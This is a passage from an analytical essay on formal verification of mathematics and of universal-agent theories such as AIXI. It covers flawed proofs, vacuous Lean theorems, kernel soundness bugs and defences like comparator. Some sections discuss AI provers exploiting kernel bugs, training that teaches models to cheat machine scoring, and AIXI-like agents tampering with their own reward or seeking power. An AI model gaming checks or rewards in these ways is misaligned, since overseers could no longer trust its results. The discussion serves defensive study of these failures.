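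$$2K(Q)\le 3K(P)+D+c$$

for some constant $c$. This allows at most about $2^{(3K(P)+D+c)/2}$ winners, and each adds an error of the order of $K(P)+D$.

Lemma 5 was added later, with the polynomial bounds for restricted classes, which Milovanov had only hoped for in 2020. The bounds rely on the fact that a hypothesis can't have the best score if too many equally complex ones fit the string as well as it does. Suppose 1,024 equally complex hypotheses all fit the same string well. A program can list the class and divide the list into groups of roughly that size, and specifying a group takes about 10 bits fewer than specifying one member. The average of a group also belongs to the class, and it gives the string at least about 1/1,024 of the probability that a well-fitting member gives, which adds at most about 10 bits to its score. Since the score counts complexity three times, the average scores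 about 30 − 10 = 20 lower than the hypotheses themselves, apart from logarithmic terms, so none of them could have had the lowest score.

However, the hypotheses win on strings of different lengths. Milovanov used Lemma 5 to show that each hypothesis also fitted the shortest of these strings. Adding the missing $K(P)$ term makes the lemma true but too weak, because the argument then allows exponentially many winners again. The library still contains proofs of corrected polynomial bounds, both for each random sequence and on average, so the repair must involve more than adding the term.

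### Gaps in proofs

Sometimes a theorem is true but its printed proof does not establish it. The library records one possible case, in *Random strings and truth-table degrees of Turing complete c.e. sets* (Cai, Downey and colleagues, 2014). The paper studies what one can compute from a list of the random strings. A string is random if a given universal machine has no program for it that is shorter than the string itself. The paper considers *truth-table reductions*, which are programs that fix in advance which strings they will look up and what they will answer for every possible result. Theorem 4.1 states that for any noncomputable set $X$, there is a universal prefix-free machine such that no truth-table reduction computes $X$ from that machine's random strings.

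The proof builds three machines at once and treats each as a game. The opponent stands for an ordinary universal machine that all three must imitate. A move makes some strings permanently nonrandom by giving them short programs, and each player has a limited total program weight to use.

Suppose a reduction answers 1 only if string $a$ is random and string $b$ is not. A player who wants the answer 1 can make $b$ non-random by giving it a short program, but a player who wants 0 can then do the same to $a$, which makes the answer 0. If the players have equal budgets, the builder can always force one of the two answers. If the builder can force 0 on one machine and 1 on another, the reduction does not compute the same set from both. If the forced answers always agreed with each other and with $X$, one could compute $X$ by computing the forced answers, but $X$ is not computable.

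The opponent can spoil a game by exceeding its budget. The builder then restarts, using the third machine to restore the earlier agreement. Lemma 4.3 states that for each reduction the builder eventually succeeds and stops acting. The printed proof of this lemma appears to have a gap, and the Lean version changes the construction at that point. According to the library's description, the authors have not confirmed that there is a gap.

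Lean has checked the theorem with the modified construction, so the theorem holds. Lean cannot check whether the original proof had a gap, because that is a judgement about prose, and the proof may have left a reason unstated. The fault in Lemma 5 is more certain because Lean's kernel can check a counterexample.

Group theory provides a firmer example of a gap. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean version, about 43.1 million lines long, that dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under human direction. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group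 Theorem, a key step in the proof.

虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Walter's 1986 proof relied on a closure claim (roughly, that certain steps never lead outside a given family of groups) that fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. According to the report, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which builds on a theory that Solomon developed in 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem Walter set out to prove is true, although his proof was wrong.

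### Printed claims that are false

Formalisation showed that the textbook-style answer about DIMCID, the program that turned out to defect against everyone, was false. Milovanov's library contains other examples of such errors, from a July 2026 paper about dimension and complexity.

Dinowitz (2026), in *Point-to-set principles in dynamical systems*, calculates the dimension of a set from the complexity of its points. For example, the Cantor set consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base three using only the digits 0 and 2. Specifying the first $k$ base-three digits takes about $k$ bits for a typical point in the set and about $1.585k$ bits for a typical number. The ratio, 0.63, is the dimension of the set. Dinowitz extends this method to *dynamical systems*, in which a rule moves every point at each step.

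The Lean version follows a corrected plan of the paper. It proves the main characterisations of dimension and gives counterexamples to the paper's false claims. The library's front page does not list those claims, but a theorem in the paper's introduction shows how easily a false claim can arise.

The theorem concerns an equation named after Rufus Bowen. Suppose that tracking a point takes $h$ bits per step, and that each step has a positive cost $u$. The number of bits per unit of cost, $h/u$, is a kind of dimension, and it is the value of $s$ that solves

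$$h-su=0.$$

For a set of several such systems, the left side becomes the least upper bound of their separate values. Dinowitz states that the equation has a solution whenever the bits per step are finite and the costs have an upper limit.

A counterexample combines infinitely many systems that each need 1 bit per step, where the $n$th system has cost $1/n$. The left side for that system is $1-s/n$. For any positive $s$, this approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the left side for the whole set is 1. If $s$ is zero or negative, the left side is at least 1. The equation therefore has no solution, and the dimension is infinite. The claim becomes true if the costs also have a positive lower bound, a condition that appears later in the same theorem.

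### Premises that nobody stated

A missing premise can be harder to notice when it concerns how large a number has to be. For example, one step in the theory *Closer_To_Diagonal*, part of an Isabelle proof about Ramsey numbers in combinatorics, uses the condition $\gamma>3/20$. The step requires $\gamma k/30$ to exceed $k/200$ by more than an error term that grows more slowly than $k$.

At $\gamma=3/20$ the two quantities are equal. For any larger $\gamma$, the difference eventually exceeds the error as $k$ grows, but the $k required$ increases without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 3/20. If the error were $\sqrt k$, a $\gamma$ 1/300 above 3/20 would require $k$ to exceed 81 million, and a $\gamma$ 1/3,000 above it would require more than 8.1 billion. A single threshold for $k$ therefore works only if $\gamma$ exceeds 3/20 by at least a fixed amount. The Isabelle version adds 1/300 to the bound.

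Specialists may know about a premise without writing it down. According to Fortune, when Scott Kominers asked colleagues about the assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved, they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew about it. This shared knowledge helps other specialists, but not someone who relies only on the published text to apply the theorem.

### How common are such errors?

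The classification of finite simple groups gives a rough base rate of errors. The original proof spans more than 500 articles, according to Axiom. 虎嗅网 reports 34 major logical deviations in it, about one per 440 pages or 15 articles, and describes one that required a new theorem.

A careful reader can usually correct minor errors. In the 2020 version of the prediction paper, Milovanov gives a constant as $2^{-3K(P)-D}$ where the argument needs $2^{3K(P)+D}$. The wrong sign does not affect the result, and the later version corrects it, but a proof assistant would have rejected the line.

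The rate in Milovanov's library looks much higher. Besides a survey, its front page names five research papers whose theorems the library covers, and it reports a problem in three of them. All three papers kept their main results, at least in corrected form. But five papers are too few for a reliable rate, and one of the three problems is the unconfirmed gap. Specialists who depended on the classification had also scrutinised it for decades, whereas Dinowitz's paper was only a few months old.

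Unchecked papers provide another comparison. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45 per cent of them with Lean code. By mid-November, three of the papers without code had been withdrawn because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. That is under 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers without code, but the figure includes only errors found by then.

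### True theorems that say little

People found some of the most important faults in universal AI without a proof assistant. For example, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states as a theorem that the universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities on exactly the random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample refutes half of this claim.

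The other half, that the predictions converge on no other sequences, also fails. Consider a coin that lands heads on toss $n$ with probability $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt n}$, so that its bias slowly fades. With probability one, the universal prior's predictions converge to these probabilities, and therefore to ½. Milovanov shows that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, the squared differences between their probabilities along that sequence have a finite sum. For the fading coin and a fair coin, the squared differences are $1/(4n)$, and their sum is infinite. Typical sequences from the fading coin are therefore not random for a fair coin, even though the predictions converge to ½. Anyone trying to formalise the theorem would have been unable to prove either half.

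The theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, so a proof assistant would have accepted it. Leike and Hutter exposed its weakness by showing that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all lower semicomputable environments. When a theorem attributes a good property to an agent, formalisers could routinely check for this weakness by trying to prove that some other agent lacks the property.

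Bayes optimality would pass a check that some agent is not optimal, even with a dogmatic prior, because an agent that departs from the policy the prior favours is not optimal under that prior. To find the problem of bad priors, Leike and Hutter had to choose a policy first and then look for a universal prior that made it optimal.

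## What can still be wrong when the proof checks?

A proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of mistake does little harm, because nobody can finish the proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof becomes easier.

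### Statements that are too easy to prove

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately includes a mistake of this kind. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's formal version requires the sum minus the even number to be 0, rather than requiring the two to be equal. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below 0, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0.

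The proof passed six kernel checks and used no extra axioms. But when Karazoupis tried the pair on 999,998 targets, it was a genuine solution for only one. Testing the target 20 alone would expose the fault.

The easiest way to test a definition is to work out a small case by hand. Pfaffelhuber (2026), in *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game*, studies a game in which a player tosses some coins, sets aside at least one head, and tosses the rest again. The player wins once every coin has been set aside and loses if a toss produces no heads. The paper defines the best possible chance of winning by a recursion, so a reader has to judge whether the recursion describes the game. With two coins that land heads 60 per cent of the time, the chance of two heads at once is 0.36. The chance of exactly one head is 0.48, and the player then wins with probability 0.6 by tossing the remaining coin.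 The total chance of winning is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648, and the formal definition should give the same number.

Pfaffelhuber also put the main statements and their seven shared definitions in two short files. A reader who trusts Lean needs to read only those files. Other projects require much more reading. According to Xena, the statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

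The best evidence Xena gives that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable evidence for a classification, because if a group on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false. It is weaker evidence for an optimality theorem about agents, because a faulty definition of value could make all policies equally good. Every policy would then be optimal, and the theorem would be easier to prove.

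AI can help compare formal statements with the originals. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a workflow for economics and computer science papers in which one language model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and a second compares the result with the original. Garg warns that the models may share blind spots, so people also review the statements on a dashboard, and this review is the bottleneck. The workflow also reports any extra assumptions the formal proof needed. In one paper, for example, a strict inequality held only if certain probabilities stayed at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

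### Two statements of one conjecture

A stronger test is for two people to formalise the same statement separately. This happened in 2026 with a conjecture about *natural latents*, part of a theory of why different minds might form the same concepts.

Suppose two weather stations each record whether it rained, along with some unrelated instrument noise. Whether it rained is a natural latent of the two records, because either record reveals it, and once it is known, neither record gives any information about the other. Real data satisfy these conditions only approximately. If $X$ and $Y$ are the records and $V$ is a latent, which may include some randomness of its own, the total error is

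$$I(X;Y\mid V)+I(V;X\mid Y)+I(V;Y\mid X).$$

Here $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ share once $C$ is known. The first term measures what the records still share once $V$ is known. The other two each measure what $V$ adds about one record when the other is already known.

A *deterministic* latent $\Gamma$ is a function of the two records. Its last two error terms are $H(\Gamma\mid X)$ and $H(\Gamma\mid Y)$, the uncertainty about $\Gamma$ that remains after seeing only $X$ or only $Y$. The conjecture is that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any $X$ and $Y$ with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most $C$ times that of any $V$.

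John Wentworth and David Lorell thought they had proved a result of this kind, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. Lorell then spent about a month getting AI models to write a Lean proof, and they succeeded with $C=1771$. Lorell had not gone through the proof carefully and did not publish a prose version.

Another researcher had written a formal statement of the conjecture, without AI, before Lorell announced the proof. A little extra Lean code derives this second statement from Lorell's theorem. The researcher checked the result with Lean's *comparator*, a tool that tests whether a proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted file. Anyone who accepts that the second statement expresses the conjecture therefore doesn't need to read Lorell's definitions or the proof.

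Later work on the conjecture shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended result. One contributor reduced the constant to 698 in an intermediate theorem, while the project's main theorems still gave 1771. Another extended the result to more than two records and was happy with the formal definitions after reading them, but then noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. Contributors corrected the second problem and eventually brought the constant for two records below 7.

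Small changes in wording can also make the conjecture false. One researcher wanted a deterministic latent whose first error term was no larger than $V$'s, with only the other two terms allowed to grow by a constant factor. That version is false because, for any constant, some examples require a larger factor.

### Theorems about nothing

A theorem can match its informal version closely and still have hypotheses that nothing satisfies. Lean accepts this one:

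```
theorem big_value {Policy : Type*} (V : Policy → ℝ) (best : Policy)
    (h : ∀ q, V q < V best) : V best = 1000000 :=
  absurd (h best) (lt_irrefl _)
```

`V q` is the value of policy `q`. The hypothesis `h` requires `best` to have a higher value than every policy, and the conclusion is that its value is exactly a million. "Every policy" includes `best` itself, and no number is less than itself, so the hypothesis is contradictory. The proof works because a contradiction implies anything. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. Changing `<` to `≤` removes the contradiction, and Lean then rejects the proof.

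One can test for this by looking for a concrete example that satisfies all the hypotheses. Two policies with values 0 and 1 satisfy the repaired hypothesis, but nothing satisfies the original. An example that is too simple can miss a problem. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's faulty continuity axiom, so a test with that agent would not have revealed the fault.

An example that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses should also resemble the theorem's intended use. Zhang's theorem about Q-learning applies to many environments, but not to any whose states are whole histories. For AIXI, the relevant example is the class of all lower semicomputable environments. Showing that this class satisfies a theorem's hypotheses requires a formal list of those environments, which may be more work than proving the theorem.

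### Mathematics taken on trust

Authors sometimes declare a missing result as an axiom and prove the rest. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) did this in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, a paper on training neural networks to represent data. They suppose that hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, generate the network's inputs. Training gives similar representations to related inputs, such as two frames of a video, and keeps the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. The main theorem is that if the hidden variables are also Gaussian, the best possible network recovers them up to a rotation or reflection.

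The proof compares how strongly features correlate between two related observations. If each hidden variable has a correlation of 0.95, so does a linear feature of it, while a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90. A feature whose variance is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has a correlation of about 0.94. Any nonlinear distortion therefore lowers the correlation, so the best network is linear. Lean checked this reasoning, but the project took the classical results behind the rule about powers of 0.95 as axioms because Mathlib lacked the necessary theory.

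An appendix sorts the axioms into five groups. Many are textbook results, but some do a large part of the work. One theorem covers networks that meet the training goals only approximately, and bounds the recovery error by $D+(\varepsilon+D)^2$. Here $D$ is a limit on the nonlinear part $W$ of the representation, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far its covariance is from the ideal. Two of the axioms are

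$$\text{error}=\|M-Q\|^2+W\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|M-Q\|\le\varepsilon+W,$$

where $M$ is the linear part and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Once Lean has checked that $W\le D$, the bound follows by substitution. Klindt and colleagues describe their axioms as standard background lemmas, which is generous for these two.

The project contains no `sorry`, so a search for that word would find none of these assumptions. As with the Coq file on complexity, a person has to judge whether the listed axioms are true. A reader can test an axiom on small cases, try to derive a contradiction from it, or look for a proof in a newer version of Mathlib. A full list like this one, or Lu's list of open obligations for self-improving agents, shows readers what to check.

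### Papers checked only in part

Lean code published with a paper may cover only part of it. Xena counted 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. Readers can avoid this confusion by first looking for the paper's main theorem in the code.

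The proof that Lean checked may differ from the printed one, even if both prove the same theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding some Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem and translating the written proof faithfully. An AI system that reaches a faulty step in the written proof may prove the theorem another way, and Lean will accept that proof. The paper shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem does not correspond to the written one.

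The theorem is proved in either case, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the argument, for example to extend a proof about AIXI to an agent with a different exploration rule. They need the written steps to be correct, and the Lean check doesn't show that they are unless someone has matched them to the code.

### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, but the disproof was invalid. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the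 report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. The kernel processes such a type by building a simplified copy. If the type had a parameter that none of its data used, the copy omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could then lead to a contradiction. Nanoda checked that position but had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier. A third kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, used this part of the official design and had the same bug as the official kernel.

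People and AI systems looking for weaknesses found more that summer. The table combines de Moura's account with the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Each of these bugs made it possible to prove a contradiction.

| Date of fix, 2026 | Bug | Who found it | Other checks that catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Some definitions could contain undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
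| 28 July | The kernel skipped unused parameters | Ramana Kumar | Current nanoda |
| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 21 August | A skipped check let a proof reveal data that Lean must ignore | Selsam, with internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

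The fourth bug is dangerous because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. If Lean let a user extract the number 0 from one proof of a statement and 1 from another, then 0 would equal 1.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof that Lean's editor marked as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up strings. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

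An ordinary user is unlikely to trigger the three August bugs by accident, because they all require deliberately constructed input (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). They matter most when the person or system that produced the proof might try to exploit them.

### Defences against a dishonest proof

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones. The distinction matters because a Lean project can run its own code while Lean processes the project. That code can even change what the word `theorem` does, so if a project may be malicious, neither the text on the screen nor the output of `#print axioms` can be trusted.

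Comparator checks proofs from untrusted projects. A reviewer puts the intended statement in a trusted file. The tool then runs the project in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the trusted statement using only the permitted axioms. This blocks tricks that happen before the proof reaches the kernel, but it doesn't protect against every bug in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug could get past it.

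The remedy for kernel bugs is to check the same proof with several kernels. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, doubted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this helps. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel errors that OpenAI's AI had found by then. But nanoda missed one of the August bugs, so a second kernel reduces the risk without removing it. A second kernel helps most when its developers have not copied the first.

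By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs them all. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, no programming mistake in con-leche's checking rules can let a contradiction through. The official kernel checked this proof. The compiler could still introduce an error, so the developers also produced a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

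People disagree about how far AI provers will exploit the bugs that remain. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers.

That specialist argues that AI companies train models on Lean because a machine can score the results, and that such training often teaches models to cheat. The other specialist also expects models to exploit new bugs, but thinks experts will notice quickly because the tricks are fragile. For example, if one prints the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code and has Lean read it again, Lean reports an error. The second argument is persuasive for short proofs, but less reassuring for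 a project with millions of lines, where the suspicious part is harder to find.

If its authors are honest, a formalised agent theory is more likely to contain a mistaken definition than a kernel exploit, because an exploit requires unusual code and a kernel bug that nobody has fixed.

### How to judge a formalised agent theory

Suppose someone announces a machine-checked theorem about AIXI. A reader could check it in this order:

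1. Find the formal version of the main theorem and every definition it uses. Check which environments, policies and universal machines it covers, and whether a constant may depend on any of them.
2. Calculate a small case by hand. In Wyeth and Hutter's example with two actions, always choosing the riskier action is worth ⅔ by the recursive definition of value, 0 by the iterative one and 4/3 by the worst-case one, if the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. This one example shows which definition the project uses.
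3. Look closely at subtraction, division and infinite sums, where Lean may return 0 instead of an error.
4. Ask for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, with at least two environments that have different best actions. Then ask for an agent that lacks the property in the theorem.
5. List the axioms. If there are any beyond Lean's standard three, read each one as carefully as the theorem.
6. If AI wrote the proof or its origin is unknown, build it in a sandbox, run comparator, and recheck it with current versions of several kernels.
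7. If a lot depends on the result, ask a second person to formalise the statement without seeing the first version, and then prove that the first version implies the second.

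## How much should machine checking raise confidence in these theories?

A theorem about universal agents supports a conclusion about real agents if the theorem follows from its premises, the formal statement is the intended one, and the premises are true of those agents. Machine checking nearly settles whether the theorem follows, but it gives much less assurance that the statement is the intended one and none that the premises are true of real agents.

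### A three-factor model

As an invented example, suppose someone gives the statement a 0.9 chance of being the intended one, the premises a 0.2 chance of holding, and the theorem a 0.95 chance of following from them before it is checked. The whole argument then has a 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.171 chance of being sound. A successful check might raise 0.95 to 0.999, and the product to 0.180. If the proof had started at 0.6, the same check would have raised the product from 0.108 to 0.180. However good the check, the product cannot exceed 0.2 without new evidence about the premises.

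Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split arguments about catastrophic risk in a similar way, into theory, model and calculation. They also take account of something the simple product leaves out, which is that a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Let $s$ be the chance that the argument is sound, and $b$ the chance that the conclusion is true if the argument is not sound. A sound argument makes its conclusion true, so the conclusion's total chance is

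$$s+(1-s)\,b.$$

Suppose other evidence puts $b$ at 0.3.

| Chance that the theorem follows | Chance that the argument is sound | Chance that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.108 | 0.376 |
| 0.95 | 0.171 | 0.420 |
| 0.999 | 0.180 | 0.426 |

Other evidence makes the conclusion more likely, and it also makes the check matter less.

A second argument for a conclusion adds the most support if it can succeed where the first fails. Kim and Lee provide a partial example. Their agent predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment, and they prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable. Earlier agents with guarantees of this kind, including AIXI variants, all used explicit models. A conclusion that holds for both designs depends less on how real agents are built. But both proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include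 the truth, so both could fail for the same reason.

In the model, premises are also either true or false. No real agent has AIXI's unlimited computing power, so the 0.2 has to mean the chance that a real agent is close enough to AIXI for the conclusion to hold. Ord and colleagues make the same allowance when they ask whether a theory is adequate for a purpose, as Newtonian mechanics is for asteroids but not for electrons. A theorem about exact optimality doesn't establish how close an agent must be. Proving a version with error bounds could therefore add more confidence than checking the exact version.

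### How often are proofs and statements wrong?

Surveys by AI reviewers suggest that errors are common in published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 AI papers, most often in mathematics and formulas. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports errors in 9.6 per cent of papers on numerical analysis and 11.4 per cent of those on dynamical systems.

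These figures are poor estimates of the chance that a main theorem is false. A wrong sign can count as a mistake, and the reviewers make mistakes too. Rivin's system found faults in seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and for four of them the verdict was that both Euler and the system were wrong. Rivin also gives the error rate for category theory as 6.1 per cent in some places and 0 in others.

The evidence about statements is better. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. People wrote and reviewed every statement by hand, and AI models then audited them. For seven papers, the audit found that the printed theorem was false without a further assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem bounds a positive probability by a multiple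 of $\log\ell$. The bound is 0 when $\ell=1$, so the theorem needs $\ell\ge2$.

For another 11 papers, the formal statement itself was wrong, even after the human review, so the chance that a reviewed statement in this sample was faithful was about 0.78. The team fixed the errors before releasing the statements, and nobody had reported another by October. A first formalisation of AIXI might be less likely to be faithful, because 36 of the 50 statements needed only definitions already in Mathlib, while AIXI needs several new ones.

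The team took ten months to write the statements. Outside groups, mostly using AI provers, submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them within seven weeks of their release on a public leaderboard. The groups had different budgets and amounts of human help, so the results can't be used to rank the provers. But they suggest that, for many theorems, writing a correct formal statement now takes more human time than finding a formal proof.

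### Where checking helps most

Longer proofs offer more chances for error. Ord and colleagues suggest that a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not unreasonable. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a three-step proof has a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, and a thousand-step proof has a 63 per cent chance. Many mistakes are harmless, but repairing a serious one can take years. The magazine Plus reports that a problem in the first proof of the classification of finite simple groups took nine years and a paper of more than 1,000 pages to fix. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists Axiom Math's counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the same classification.

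Solomonoff's convergence proof is short, and many people have read it since 1978, so machine checking adds little confidence. It would add more for the proofs about Inq and reflective oracles, because they are longer and newer, and the first published solution to the grain of truth problem turned out to be incomplete.

Machine checking a textbook proof adds to decades of human reading, but an AI-written proof may have had no careful human reader, so the check may have to replace that reading. For Lorell's first proof about natural latents, for example, Lean's acceptance was most of the evidence that the theorem followed.

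Checking is also valuable when a theorem becomes a premise in other arguments. According to Fortune, Kominers had taught Aumann's theorem dozens of times and built on it in research before an AI system flagged its unproved assumption. Safety arguments about universal agents reuse theorems in the same way. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter review arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power to control their own reward, and present a variant meant to avoid this. AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit whose core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, plans to prove safety results about such variants and adapt the best methods to agents based on language models.

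If a safety argument needs five theorems, each with an independent 0.95 chance of following from its premises, the chance that all five do is 0.77. If checking raises each chance to 0.999, the combined chance rises to 0.995. This is a much larger gain than for a single theorem, although the argument still depends on how far its premises hold for real agents.

### Do powerful agents come to resemble AIXI?

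In its July 2026 announcement, AIXI Labs stated its belief that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It granted that the claim needs more rigour. Among its open questions are how limits on computing affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve. (Hutter and Wyeth had already shown, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that one obvious way of including the agent in its own world model can fail.)

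The claim covers both prediction and goals. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend the part about prediction. Past data alone never determine future data, so every learner needs an initial bias. They recommend a bias towards short programs that can consult everything the learner already has access to, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove that a rival predictor's advantage over this form of Solomonoff induction is at most the extra information the rival's code contains about the data, up to a constant. For example, a rival that stored the results of next year's 1,000 evenly matched games could reduce its log loss by about 1,000 bits, while storing 1,000 unrelated random bits would give it almost no advantage.

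The proof takes a few lines, so checking it with a proof assistant would add little confidence. It is less certain that real neural networks come close to this ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a wide network with random parameters is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could. This suggests a bias towards simplicity. But they acknowledge that narrow networks are not the same as short programs, and that nobody knows whether the bias extends to all short programs or what it implies for practical training methods.

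Sterkenburg argues that calling a learning method an approximation of Solomonoff induction has almost no content. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that, within some time limit, runs only that predictor. Even Laplace's rule of succession would then count as an approximation. Ebtekar and colleagues address the general problem of choosing a machine by including all of the learner's background information. This makes comparing a network with Solomonoff induction meaningful only if one fixes the machine and the background before looking at the network. Ebtekar and colleagues allow the background to include a pretrained network's weights, in which case a short program can reproduce the network's predictions, however poor they are.

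*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that finding a simplicity bias in neural networks does not explain why the bias leads to good predictions on new data. Ebtekar and colleagues have an answer for their ideal predictor, which is that no accessible rival can do much better. This answer applies to a network only if someone can show how close the network is to the ideal.

The dispute over goals is sharper, because AIXI also chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A critic who replied to AIXI Labs accepted that one can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to think that today's training methods produce such a sequence. AIXI's goal is reward itself, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. This difference matters a great deal for an agent that could tamper with its own score, but hardly at all for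 a game-playing program that is too weak to cheat.

According to the critic, developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on separate tasks because this combination conveys what they want fairly well, and they will train on longer tasks only if it still does. The critic prefers to model the problem as an *assistance game*, in which an agent helps a person whose goals it has to infer.

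This is a good argument that developers are not trying to build AIXI. It does not show that they will avoid building something like it, because training may reinforce behaviour that they did not intend. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, expects future systems to receive frequent reward-based updates during long tasks, which would give them an incentive to seek reward across a very wide range of situations. Wyeth argues that a system that generalises well from this training should generalise somewhat as AIXI would, and describes three ways in which it might not:

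- The system may change its behaviour after deployment, when rewards no longer update it in the same way.
- It may reflect on its own nature and stop caring about reward.
- It may have learned to pursue something else that happened to accompany reward during training.

Wyeth has come to take the last two less seriously, but the last is a strong objection to convergence. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in every training situation. Concluding that the system has learned to seek reward itself requires assuming that training favours that goal over the others, and the theorems about AIXI provide no evidence for this. Wyeth also concedes that reinforcement learning produces a policy without revealing any explicit planning, and that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, at best.

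Wyeth has provisionally adopted the more cautious position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problem of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if real agents do not converge to AIXI. But this position gives less support to safety claims, because a method that provably makes AIXI safe might not work on an agent with a different design.

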